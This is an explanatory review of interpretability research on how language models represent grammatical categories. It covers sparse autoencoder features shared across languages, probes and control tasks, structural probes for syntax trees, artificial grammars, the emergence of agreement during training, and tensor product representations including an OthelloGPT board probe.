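In Pythia-70M, the feature that promotes plural verbs also promotes French *sont*, Portuguese *são* and Italian *hanno*. Brinkmann and colleagues systematically studied this sharing of features between languages in a set of 23, including Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Turkish and most of the larger European languages.

The researchers compared Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English text, with Aya-23-8B, trained for all 23 languages. They trained autoencoders without labels on vectors from each model's middle layer. They then used labelled sentences from Universal Dependencies to find the grammatical features. For each language and each concept, such as number, gender or tense, they trained a probe and picked out the 32 features that most affected its output.

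The sets of features for the same concept overlapped by up to 50% across languages. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. The overlap was about as large in Llama as in Aya, so a model does not seem to need balanced training text to share features across languages. The sets for different concepts overlapped less, by 14% on average, but those for masculine and singular overlapped by 41%. Many languages express these two together, as French does in *il*.

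The researchers then removed the features that mattered in at least two languages. The average performance of Llama's probes fell to 61%, which the researchers describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it almost as much, to 64%.

A probe is not part of the model, so these results do not show that the model uses the features. To test whether it does, Brinkmann and colleagues had the models translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they steered one feature at a time. Steering a single feature was often enough to change, for example, present tense to past, though not for every concept, and other grammatical properties rarely changed. On more varied text, steering sometimes failed or produced nonsense, and the researchers had to tune its strength for each concept and language. They also noticed that some features with a large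 effect on a probe had little effect on the model's output.

Training the autoencoders mostly on English text may have exaggerated the sharing, because it gave them fewer examples from which to form features for other languages. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) used autoencoders trained on multilingual text and found 540 features in Llama 3.2 1B that were each specific to one of 15 languages. Most of these were in the middle and late layers, while features shared by nine or more languages were mostly in the early and middle layers. These results are compatible with those of Brinkmann and colleagues, who examined only a middle layer.

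### Categories that a probe has to invent

Another approach gives a probe very little information and checks which categories it forms. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, trained a probe to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a phrase is a named entity. It never learned whether the entity was a person, a date or something else, but it had 32 internal classes. The probability of "yes" for a vector x is

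P = σ(log Σ exp(wᵢ · x))

where σ is the logistic sigmoid and each class i has its own learned vector wᵢ. With two classes whose scores wᵢ · x are 2 and −1, the sum is 7.39 + 0.37 = 7.76, and P is 7.76/8.76, or 0.89. The probe assigns the phrase to the class with the higher score. Two further terms in the training objective encourage it to use many classes overall but only one for each phrase.

The researchers applied the probe to BERT and to ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, and compared the classes with linguists' labels. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and coverage, for some types of named entity.

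| Type | BERT | ELMo |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Organisation | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Person | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Event | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Law | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Language | 0.01 | 0.01 |

ELMo's vectors yield a clear class for people, and BERT's yield one for dates. Neither model's vectors yield a class for events, laws or languages. Michael and colleagues suggest that recognising these categories takes more knowledge of the world. These categories may also be too rare for a probe that has to spread its phrases over many classes.

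The probe made one distinction that was not in the linguists' labels. The labels separate cardinal numbers (*three*) from ordinals (*third*), but the probe grouped small cardinals, up to about seven, with ordinals and kept larger numbers separate.

The match was looser for grammar. The probe grouped question phrases together and complete clauses together. It also tended to put subjects, objects and other dependents of a verb in the same classes, so it separated them from determiners better than from one another. It did distinguish the two main participants, roughly the agent and the thing acted on, when the task concerned semantic roles. In English these usually come before and after the verb, so position may explain the result. The probe also split each of these roles into finer classes, perhaps because the eater in *eat* and the owner in *own* have little in common.

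The same patterns appeared in repeated runs of the probe. A class that matches a linguistic category is stronger evidence than the success of an ordinary probe, because an ordinary probe receives the categories as labels. A missing category is weaker evidence, because the method can overlook structure that is present, as Michael and colleagues acknowledge.

### Clusters in BERT

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) grouped BERT's vectors for about 210,000 words in news sentences without using labels. They repeatedly merged the most similar groups until 1,000 clusters remained. Three annotators then examined 279 clusters from the last layer and judged 243 of them (87%) meaningful.

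The annotators needed 174 labels to describe the clusters, of which 152 concerned meaning, 11 spelling, 10 word forms and only one syntax. This is partly because the researchers had excluded closed-class words such as determiners and prepositions.

The researchers also compared all 1,000 clusters with existing linguistic labels and counted a match if at least 90% of a cluster's words had the same label. Parts of speech matched 30% of the clusters, or 50% after they merged the tags into nine broad classes. Phrase types matched only 6%. Capitalisation, which is not usually considered a grammatical category, matched 23%.

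This criterion measures precision but not coverage. A cluster of baseball players' names counts as a match for "proper noun" even though it contains only a tiny fraction of all proper nouns. The result therefore shows that many of BERT's clusters consist mostly of one part of speech, but not that BERT has a single group for all nouns or all verbs.

The new distinctions were mostly finer than the standard labels. Part-of-speech tags treat all numbers alike, but the clusters separate percentages from sums of money. Other clusters separate land, sea and flying animals. One cluster combines *mothers* and *aunt* with *housekeeper* and *nanny*, even where the sentence doesn't indicate the person's sex. Dalvi and colleagues regard this as a bias from the training data. A researcher working from a list of grammatical categories would not have looked for it.

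### Different runs, split categories and uncertain names

An autoencoder's training starts from random values, and different starting values can produce different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their starting values. They matched each feature with its closest counterpart in the other autoencoder and counted it as shared if the two were similar enough in both the encoder and the decoder. Only 42% of the features were shared for a layer of Pythia-160M, and 30% for a layer of Llama 3 8B. Even among nine autoencoders trained for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

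Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so a single autoencoder probably misses real patterns. But the most frequently active features tended to recur, and one of the closest matches was a feature for adverbs of frequency, such as *often*. A common category like the plural may therefore be more stable than the average feature. Solinsky and Pakhomov report no comparison between random starts, which would be the obvious check on their eight plural features. Their interventions are still valid for the features they found, because they directly test whether an edit changes the verb.

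Those eight features also show how one category, plural nouns, can split. Besides the feature for people, there is one for objects such as *lamps* and *trucks*, and another for words about art, religion and communication, such as *poems* and *saints*. The split could reflect how Pythia-70M encodes plurals, but Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their autoencoders divided some features that belong together, because several behaved almost identically. Paulo and Belrose note that a larger autoencoder may replace one feature of a smaller one with several more specific features. The number of features therefore does not reliably indicate the number of categories in the model.

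An autoencoder can also merge two categories. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, training an autoencoder to reconstruct vectors can't reliably separate two features that always occur together. If every subject in a text were also an agent, learning separate features for the two wouldn't improve the reconstruction.

Accurate reconstruction does not resolve these problems. Solinsky and Pakhomov's autoencoders explained about as much of the variation in the vectors of an untrained copy of Pythia-70M, which had learned no grammar, as in those of the trained model.

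Finally, people or other language models have to name the features. Andrylie and colleagues had one language model describe each feature and another use the description to predict whether the feature would be active in new text. The predictions were typically about 75% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Some descriptions were very broad. For example, the first model described one English feature as marking structural elements of formal or factual writing, such as numbers, dates, conjunctions and proper nouns.

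Many features may have no simple name. In the Gemma-2 models, only about a quarter of the features passed Liu and Deng's test for promoting a coherent group of tokens. Other features may help direct attention, which a list of words would not reveal. "Generate a plural verb" is a better name than most because it predicts the effect of removing the feature, and Solinsky and Pakhomov checked that prediction. "Art, religion and communication" only summarises a list of words, which another reader might summarise differently.

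## Tests against a known grammar

A researcher who names an autoencoder's features has to judge whether the names fit. The researcher can avoid that judgement by starting from text whose categories are already known, either because linguists have labelled it or because the researcher wrote the grammar that generated it.

### Trees as distances

A dependency tree links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* uses the example *The chef who went to the store was out of food*. *Store* is next to *was* in the sentence but four links from it in the tree (*store*, *to*, *went*, *chef*, *was*), while *chef* is one link from *was*. A network that predicts text could use these distances, because the chef, not the store, is out of food.

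Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether the vectors of ELMo and BERT contain such trees. Their structural probe consists of a single matrix B, which defines a squared distance between the vectors hᵢ and hⱼ of two words:

d(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ(B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

One multiplies the difference between the two words' vectors by B and adds up the squares of the resulting numbers. Training adjusts B to bring this sum as close as possible to the number of links between the words. The same B has to work for every pair of words in every sentence, and the network itself stays frozen.

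Suppose each vector had three numbers, with *was* = (0, 0, 5), *chef* = (1, 0, 2) and *store* = (1, √3, 5), and B dropped the third number.

| Pair | Links in the tree | Squared distance before B | Squared distance after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *chef*, *was* | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| *chef*, *store* | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| *store*, *was* | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the original vectors, *was* is closer to *store*. After the multiplication it is closer to *chef*, and all three distances match the tree.

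Hewitt and Manning used squared distances because they worked better in practice, as geometry would suggest. If a word has three neighbours in the tree, each is one link from the word and two links from the other neighbours. With ordinary distances, every pair of neighbours would have to lie on exactly opposite sides of the word, which is impossible for three. With squared distances, the neighbours only have to lie at right angles to each other as seen from the word, because the squared distance between any two is then 1 + 1 = 2.

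The researchers recovered a tree for each sentence by linking its words so that the total distance across the links was as small as possible. They also fitted a second matrix to make the squared length of each word's vector match the word's depth in the tree. The word with the smallest depth should be the main word of the sentence. The table shows how often the links and the main word were correct for test sentences from the Penn Treebank.

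| Vectors | Correct links (%) | Correct main word (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8 | 54.3 |
| The same, passed through an untrained LSTM layer | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |

Linking each word to the next one gets 48.9% of the links right, so much of the untrained layer's score could come from word order. The trained networks score 17 to 23 points higher than the untrained layer, which must come from what they learned. The trees also take up little space, since reducing BERT-large's 1,024 numbers per word to 64 or 128 was enough for the probe to do as well as it ever did.

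The links have no labels, which limits what the distance probe can reveal about categories. In *The boy eats one apple*, *boy* and *apple* are each one link from *eats*, so distance from the verb doesn't distinguish the subject from the object.

The researcher also chooses the trees. The treebank's scheme places *to* between *went* and *store*, whereas Universal Dependencies would link *store* directly to *went*, which puts *chef* and *store* two links apart instead of three. If probes trained on each kind of tree worked about equally well, the results wouldn't show which scheme, if any, the network follows. Hewitt and Manning partly avoid this problem by measuring distances between words, which depend less on the choice of scheme than which word governs which.

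### Has the probe learned the grammar itself?

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it might learn the grammatical task itself and need little from the network except the identity of each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful enough probe, given enough examples, can learn any task from a network's vectors if those vectors preserve all the information in the input.

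They proposed to measure this with control tasks. For parts of speech, a control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same in every context. Every *boy* might be tagged as a preposition and every *ran* as a numeral. Since the tags are unrelated to language, a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag. For dependency links, each word gets one of three arbitrary rules: always link to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

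The table shows results for the first layer of ELMo. The linear probe multiplies a word's vector by one matrix, and the bilinear probe uses one matrix to score pairs of words. The other probes are small neural networks with one hidden layer.

| Task | Probe | Real labels (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech | Network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
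| Parts of speech | Network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency links | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency links | Network, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The large probe's 97.3% accuracy on parts of speech means little, because the same probe can learn nonsense tags with 92.8% accuracy. Hewitt and Liang therefore recommend simpler probes, which lose almost no accuracy on the real task. For dependency links, the large probe learned the arbitrary rules slightly better than the grammar.

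Measuring selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent a category best. Linear probes tagged parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher for the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small advantage may arise because probes can identify words more easily from it.

High selectivity is evidence that the vectors for words with the same tag have something in common, since otherwise the probe would have to memorise the real tags too. But what they share may be a fixed property of each word, so one still needs Tenney and colleagues' comparison with context-free word vectors. Control tasks also cannot show that the network uses the category.

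### What several hundred studies found

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models, which reported 3,074 separate results. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% recovered the grammatical information they were looking for. The success rate differed little between grammatical phenomena.

The models' behaviour differed much more. Many studies measure it with BLiMP, a set of English sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not, such as *Many girls insulted themselves* and *Many girls insulted herself*. The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Median accuracy was above 85% for every type of agreement. It was below 75% for several phenomena that depend on meaning as well as form, including:

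- quantifiers, such as *every* and *some*
- words such as *ever*, which usually need a negative context
- binding, the rules for what a pronoun can refer to
- argument structure, which determines what kinds of phrases a verb can take

These medians include small, weak models. Larger models and models trained on more data generally did better, and the best one matched or surpassed people in 7 of the 11 categories.

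If probes succeed about as often on phenomena that models handle badly as on those they handle well, a probe's success is a poor guide to how well a model has learned a category. Graichen and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and warn that journals and conferences may favour positive results, which would inflate the 85%.

The evidence comes mainly from English and from BERT and its variants. English is the only language studied in 69% of the articles, and 91% include it. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. BERT dates from 2018, so there is much less evidence about the larger models in use now. Only 19% of the studies intervene in a model instead of just observing it.

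The focus on English is a particular problem for claims about categories such as subject, which are hard to separate from position in English sentences. They are easier to separate in a language such as Turkish, which marks subjects and objects with endings and has freer word order. But models also tend to do worse in languages other than English. In 1,557 results for 113 languages, accuracy rose by about seven percentage points with each step up a five-level scale of how much digital text and software a language has. A failure in a language with little support could therefore reflect a lack of training text.

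### Grammars written by the researcher

The right tree for a sentence in an artificial language is not in dispute, because the grammar produced the text, whereas linguists can disagree about the tree for an English sentence. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) used context-free grammars in *Physics of Language Models*. Such a grammar replaces each category with a sequence of smaller ones until only words are left. A rule for English, for example, might replace "sentence" with "noun phrase, verb phrase". The grammar is called context-free because a rule applies in the same way whatever surrounds the category.

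In their main experiments, the only words are the digits 1, 2 and 3, and higher numbers name the categories. In one grammar, category 10 can become 8 9 9, category 8 can become 1 2 or 3 3 1, and category 9 can become 3 3 or 1 1. One possible phrase of category 10 is 1 2 3 3 1 1. A reader who has read as far as 1 2 3 3 1 can't yet tell whether 3 3 1 is a phrase of category 8 or whether 3 3 is a phrase of category 9 and the last 1 starts a new phrase. The texts are usually 200 to 350 digits long, with phrases nested over several levels, so a reader may have to read much further to resolve such an ambiguity.

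Allen-Zhu and Li trained transformers the size of the smallest GPT-2 to predict the next digit, without giving them the categories. For each digit, a linear probe then predicted the category of the phrase containing it at every level. The table gives the probe's accuracy in percent for the hardest of the main grammars, which has three categories at each of these levels.

| Network | Smallest phrases | Second level | Third level | Fourth level | Largest phrases |
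|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with rotary positions | 100 | 97.7 | 95.2 | 93.3 | 94.2 |
| GPT-2 with fixed attention | 100 | 98.2 | 95.8 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
| DeBERTa | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 84.0 | 77.5 |
| Untrained network | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |

The first network tracks order by rotating vectors, as GPT-OSS does. Its accuracy is far above the untrained network's at every level, so learning to predict the next digit was enough for it to encode the categories. DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, learned to fill in hidden digits instead and encodes the largest phrases less well. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the surrounding digits are usually enough to fill a gap, so this task depends less on working out the whole tree. Again, the training task seems to affect how much structure a network learns.

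The second row shows that a probe reveals little about how a network works. In this version, each attention head takes a plain average over a fixed number of preceding positions, whatever the text contains. The probe does about as well as it does on the first network, but by a standard measure of error, this network's probabilities for the next digit are nearly twice as far from the true ones.

In the ordinary GPT-2 networks, Allen-Zhu and Li found that the category of a phrase can be read from the vectors at or next to its last digit, and that attention from there tends to go to the ends of nearby earlier phrases. Dynamic programming, a standard parsing method, would require this pattern. The method records which stretches of text form which categories, then joins neighbouring stretches into longer ones. To join two stretches, the network has to retrieve what it recorded at the end of the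 earlier one. The researchers conclude that the networks largely imitate this method. Their evidence is suggestive, but it comes from reading vectors and observing attention. Replacing a recorded category and checking whether the network continues the text differently would be a stronger test. The researchers also trained each network only once, so they can't say how much the details vary between runs.

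Another of their experiments is closer to learning parts of speech. They replaced the three digits with classes of words from a 300-word vocabulary, much as "noun" stands for many nouns. After training, the network's vectors for words of the same class were close together. The network could have learned the classes only from the contexts in which the words occurred, because the words had no spelling or meaning that indicated their class and the network did not start from GloVe vectors. This rules out the two alternative explanations that make many of TPRN's roles hard to interpret.

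*Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) describes how networks can do this, using an explanation from earlier theoretical work. The networks group strings that have the same relationship to the rest of the text, then do the same with the groups, building the tree level by level. In the example above, 1 2 and 3 3 1 are both phrases of category 8, so they can occur in the same places.

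Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, used a grammar more like English, with parts of speech and subject-verb-object order. They trained two-layer transformers on sentences from this grammar. When they reduced the vectors from the middle of the network to three dimensions, the words appeared to cluster by part of speech.

Because the researchers knew the categories, they could check how well different sparse autoencoders recover them. The best features from a new design, which groups vectors by distance, matched the parts of speech perfectly, with an F1 of 1. Two common designs scored lower because they rely on a flat boundary to separate each category from the rest. With ordinary text, a researcher using one of those designs might have mistaken this failure of the method for the lack of a clear category in the network.

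Artificial languages can be harder than English in some ways. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a GPT-2 with only about 100,000 weights can learn a context-free grammar derived from the Penn Treebank, so their own grammars are harder to parse than that one. But the sentences of an artificial language have no meaning, idioms or exceptions, whereas the meaning of an English sentence often determines how its words group. The experiments show that learning to predict the next word can be enough for a network to recover hidden categories when the text follows them strictly. They leave open whether a network trained on English arrives at the categories in a grammar book.

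### When grammar appears in training

The Pythia language models are useful for studying when a category appears, because researchers can inspect versions saved during training. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed number agreement in Pythia-1b and in ten training runs of Pythia-410m with different random starting values. They tested the models on pairs such as *The key to the cabinet* and *The keys to the cabinet*, and counted a pair as correct only if the model preferred *is* after the first and *are* after the second.

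The models learned agreement early and quickly. At step 512 of 143,000, they still preferred singular verbs after every subject, and all of them got fewer than 2% of the pairs right. By step 2,000, median accuracy for the ten runs was 96.9%, and the lowest was 88.5%. The median then changed little and ended at 91.7%. The early preference for singular verbs fits Solinsky and Pakhomov's proposal that these models treat singular as the default.

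The parts of the model responsible for agreement kept changing after that. To find them, the researchers used two interventions:

- For necessity, they set a group of units to their average values and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb disappeared.
- For sufficiency, they patched in the units' values from the partner sentence and measured the effect as Solinsky and Pakhomov did.

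They then counted how many units on the subject they needed to reach at least 50% on both measures. In most runs the number fell well after the model had mastered agreement, and levelled off about halfway through training. The decline was not always steady. In Pythia-1b, the number fell from 42 at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000, then rose to 41 at step 50,000. The attention heads that carry the information to the verb also changed. None of the models had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 as at the end of training.

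For the fully trained Pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues reduced the mechanism to 18 units and one attention head. The model's preference for the verb that is correct in the first sentence of a pair, measured as a difference in log probability, is 3.48 in that sentence and −3.48 in its partner. Swapping in the partner's values for these components moves the preference from 3.48 to −2.29, 83% of the way. The units on the subject respond strongly to plurals, but respond to singulars only about as much as to words that are not nouns, which also fits Solinsky and Pakhomov's proposal.

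In Solinsky and Pakhomov's prompts, the subject is the first noun. Yao and colleagues also tried prompts where it is not, such as *At the office, the guard near the doctors*. They report that the mechanism still worked under most such changes but failed when an adverb such as *often* came just before the verb. They chose some of the 18 units by hand and say that other parts of the model also contribute to agreement.

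A different measure shows a change much later in training. Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, compared sentences with transformed versions, such as *She can swim* with *Can she swim?* They averaged each sentence's last-layer vectors in Pythia-410M and measured the distance between the two averages. This distance grew throughout training, with a sharp rise around step 64,000, or 45% of the way through. They interpret the rise as a sudden transition in how the model represents structure.

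They also suggest that reasoning may require this structural information, because the distance rose along with scores on reasoning tests. However, they write in one passage that the distance follows the model's progress in predicting words more closely than its progress in reasoning, and in another they write the opposite.

The jump at step 64,000 can't be the first appearance of grammar, since models of the same design had mastered agreement some 62,000 steps earlier. It might not reflect grammar at all. The distance would also increase if all the model's vectors became longer, and reordering words or adding a question mark can change the vectors of a network that has no category for questions. One could correct for length by dividing by the typical distance between unrelated sentences. To separate grammar from mere word order, one could compare the question with an ungrammatical rearrangement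 of the same words, such as *Swim she can?*

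## What the findings imply for interpreting networks

Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions all work to some extent on the same networks, although each reveals something different. Zhang and McCoy propose that these methods all work because the networks' vectors are approximately tensor product representations (TPRs). If so, one can calculate a probe, an autoencoder or an intervention directly from the fillers and roles instead of obtaining each separately.

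Zhang and McCoy tested this on simple material. Small recurrent networks copied or reversed sequences of six numbers, each with 20 possible values. Six transformers read sentences such as *the actor will see the chef*, built from 77 occupations and five verbs. Three of the transformers are language models, including GPT-OSS-20b, and three are embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. The researchers fitted a TPR model to each network's vectors, as in the rebuilding experiments, and derived the other tools from it.

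### From analogies to probes

The oldest of these findings is the word analogy, in which *king* − *man* + *woman* comes close to *queen*. A tensor product representation (TPR) with positional roles predicts such equations. The vectors for the digit sequences 257 and 217 differ only by "5 in second place" minus "1 in second place", because the other digits match. The vectors for 350 and 310 differ by the same amount, so 217 − 310 + 350 should equal 257. In the recurrent networks, the vector closest to the result was the right one in 99.2% of cases. Calculating the difference from the TPR's own vectors worked at least as well, and needed one vector from the network instead of three.

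The derivation of a probe is longer. Suppose that a network's vector is h = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b, and that we want to know which word is the subject. There are three steps:

1. Undo the linear map. Subtract b from h and multiply by an approximate inverse of W. This recovers the TPR matrix.
2. Unbind the role. Multiply the matrix by the unbinding vector for the subject, which gives the subject's filler vector.
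3. Compare with the fillers. Take the dot product of this vector with the vector of every known word, and choose the word with the highest score.

With the two-number vectors used earlier, the matrix for *cats chase dogs* has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Suppose a network writes these four numbers in reverse order, doubles them and adds 1, so that h = (3, 3, 1, 3). Subtracting 1, halving and reversing the order recovers the matrix. Unbinding it with the subject's vector (1, −1) gives (1, 0). The dot product of this result is 1 with *cats* and 0 with *dogs*.

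All three steps are linear, so they can be combined into one probe. If h₁ to h₄ are the numbers in h, the score for *cats* as subject is (h₄ − h₃)/2 and the score for *dogs* is (h₂ − h₁)/2. A researcher who trained a probe in the usual way could find these weights without noticing that they combine an unbinding vector with a word vector. The probe for the object would look unrelated, although it uses the same two word vectors.

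The first step is difficult in practice. For the recurrent networks, the TPR matrix has 4,096 numbers but a GRU's vector has only 256, so W has no exact inverse. Zhang and McCoy use an approximation that suppresses the directions in which small errors would grow large. They tune it on vectors whose contents they know, and say they have no principled explanation for why it works so well. The table compares probes calculated this way with ordinary trained ones.

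| Network | What the probe reads | Trained probe (%) | Constructed probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingGemma | Subject | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| ModernBERT | Subject | 99.3 | 89.6 |
| Simple recurrent network, copying | Third number | 99.8 | 93.2 |
| LSTM, copying | Fifth number | 85.1 | 71.7 |
| GRU, reversing | First number | 58.7 | 57.3 |
| LSTM, reversing | First number | 65.9 | 75.6 |

Guessing would be right about 1% of the time for subjects and 5% for numbers, so the constructed probes clearly work, though some are noticeably worse than trained ones. The constructed probes also tend to do badly where trained probes do.

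Zhang and McCoy conclude from the low scores that GRUs and LSTMs encode sequences in ways that linear probes cannot fully recover. The last row makes this explanation less certain, because the constructed probe is also linear and beats the trained one by almost ten points, so the trained probe had not reached the best accuracy a linear probe could achieve. Either way, the information can be present even when a probe scores low. The GRU's probe found the first number in only 59% of sequences, but the GRU's decoder reversed every sequence correctly, and still reversed 99.96% of them when it received rebuilt vectors.

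### Constructed autoencoders and interventions

Zhang and McCoy constructed an autoencoder by giving each pair of a word and a role, such as "*actor* as subject", its own feature. The 77 subjects, 77 objects and five verbs make 159 features. They compared it with a standard autoencoder and with one that they trained to match the 159 pairs. The table shows averages over the six transformers. Feature quality is the chance that a feature is more active on a sentence with its pair than on one without it, so an uninformative feature scores 50%.

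| Autoencoder | Variation explained (%) | Feature quality (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, without labels | 98 | 89 |
| Trained with labels | 98 | 99 |
| Constructed from the TPR | 96 | 99 |

The standard autoencoder has lower quality because its training didn't specify which features to find. The labelled autoencoder is therefore a fairer comparison for the constructed one, which nearly matches its quality.

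For the three language models, the TPR itself explains between 64% and 74% of the variation in the vectors, while the autoencoder constructed from it explains at least 98%, so the 96% is not the share that the TPR explains. The TPR predicts the vector from the three words alone, whereas the autoencoder receives the vector itself and can make each feature more or less active. Its activations can therefore carry information that the presence of the words does not supply.

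In the activation patching experiment, the language models had to complete prompts such as *the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the*. To make a model answer *linguist* instead of *actor*, a researcher would normally run it on a second prompt about a linguist and copy one of the resulting vectors into the first run. Zhang and McCoy instead calculated the change as W((*linguist* − *actor*) ⊗ subject) and added it to the original vector. They compared the two methods at every layer and at 14 positions in the prompt. The effects were large or near zero in the same places, with a correlation above 0.999 in all three language models.

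### Why four successes are not four confirmations

These derivations show that the four methods would work if the vectors were TPRs, but the methods could also work if they were not. All four rely on the contributions of different words adding up. The contributions would also add up if a network had an unrelated vector for every pair of a word and a role, so that *actor* as subject had nothing in common with *actor* as object. The analogies would still cancel, a probe could still read each pair, and patching could still replace one pair with another. The results are therefore better evidence for the sum in the TPR formula than for the binding.

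Testing on withheld pairs can distinguish the two possibilities. Zhang and McCoy excluded one number from each position when they fitted the TPR for the recurrent networks, for example 2 in first place. On sequences with at least one of these pairs, the networks were right 94% of the time when given the rebuilt vectors. But most of these sequences probably contained only one such pair. By the stricter baseline of McCoy and colleagues, success on a single withheld pair proves nothing, since the leftover item can go in the leftover place. McCoy and colleagues' own tests with several withheld pairs are better evidence that networks combine words with roles in a regular way.

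The TPR also fits embedding models better than language models, explaining 90% to 94% of the variation in their vectors compared with 64% to 74%. Zhang and McCoy suggest that this is because training directly shapes an embedding model's vector to represent a whole text, whereas they took the language models' vectors from the final full stop. That may be right, but it leaves open what the remaining 26% to 36% of the variation in the language models consists of. The sentences differ only in their subject, verb and object, and the TPR can already give each of these its own contribution. Apart from fitting errors, the rest must therefore depend on combinations of words. It could, for example, reflect how plausible it is that a judge would call a chef.

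All these sentences also follow one template, in which the subject is always the second word, so the experiments can't show whether the roles are grammatical or positional. They unify the methods only for very simple structure.

### An Othello board with 192 directions

The board game Othello allows a similar comparison with more roles. Two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. OthelloGPT is a transformer trained on 20 million game transcripts, which list moves such as D3 and E3. It predicts the legal next moves almost perfectly, although the transcripts don't describe the board.

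Earlier researchers found that linear probes can read the whole board from its vectors. Each square is empty, belongs to the player whose turn it is, or belongs to the opponent. With three directions for each of 64 squares, this takes 192 separate directions. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether these directions have parts in common. They treated squares as roles and the three states, which they call colours, as fillers. Their probe turns the network's vector of 512 numbers into a matrix B and scores each combination of a square s and a colour c as

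score = r_s · (B f_c)

Here r_s is the vector for the square, the same for all colours, and f_c is the vector for the colour, the same for all squares. With 52 numbers for each square and two for each colour, this probe read the board with 99% accuracy, as the separate linear probes did, but with 56,582 learned numbers instead of 98,304.

Most of the saving from 192 directions to 104 requires no shared structure. A probe only has to compare the three colours on each square, and two directions per square are always enough for that, which brings the total down to 128. The TPR probe uses 52 × 2 = 104. When Lee and colleagues gave it 64 numbers per square, it was just the original 192 directions in another form. They also compressed the linear probes to the size of the TPR probe with a general-purpose method, and accuracy reached only 85%. But this comparison favours the TPR probe, because they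 trained it to be accurate after compression and did not retrain the compressed linear probes.

The square vectors are better evidence of shared structure. For each square, Lee and colleagues found the squares with the most similar vectors, and about 60% of these were next to it on the board. The number of rows and columns between two squares explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. This fell to 24% in a control that kept the real board positions but replaced OthelloGPT's vectors with sums of random vectors, one for each square and colour. If OthelloGPT used 192 unrelated directions, there would be no reason to expect the extra similarity between neighbours.

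The researchers also edited the network's vectors to change the colour of a square, and the predicted moves changed almost exactly as the rules of Othello require. This shows that OthelloGPT uses the information. Edits with the separate linear directions worked about as well, so the result does not favour the TPR over them. In both cases the researchers tried many edit strengths for every test position, which makes success more likely.

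Lee and colleagues state that they are not claiming OthelloGPT represents the board as a TPR. A second version of their probe, with separate vectors for rows, columns and colours, was also nearly perfect, so at least two ways of dividing the board into parts fit the same network.

### A feature may have parts

A feature that looks like a single concept may be a filler bound to a role. An autoencoder could list "*actor* as subject" and "*actor* as object" as two unrelated features. If the examples that activate the first feature most strongly were about actors, a researcher might label it "actor". Removing it would leave the model's information about actors in object position intact, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the label was bad or that the model stores the word twice.

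The same could be true of grammatical features. In Pythia-70M, Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature that tracks whether the subject of the main clause is plural. This feature could be indivisible, or it could be "plural" bound to "main subject", in which case the network should represent a plural object in a related way. The feature's name is not enough to tell which, but researchers could fit shared fillers and roles to most of an autoencoder's features and test whether they predict the vectors of the remaining features. They should repeat the test on several autoencoders, because autoencoders trained from different starting values find different features.

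Every method of interpretation assumes something about what the basic parts of a representation are. McCoy and colleagues argue that a wrong assumption makes the analysis uninformative. Inspecting individual units will miss a category that the network encodes in a direction across many units, and a list of directions cannot represent what two directions share. McCoy and colleagues recommend that future methods allow for fillers multiplied by roles. However, the TPR probes and most of the rebuilding experiments require a person to specify the roles in advance. Lee and colleagues give this as a limitation of their own probes. An autoencoder does not require this, so it can find categories that nobody expected.

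### Three views of symbols in networks

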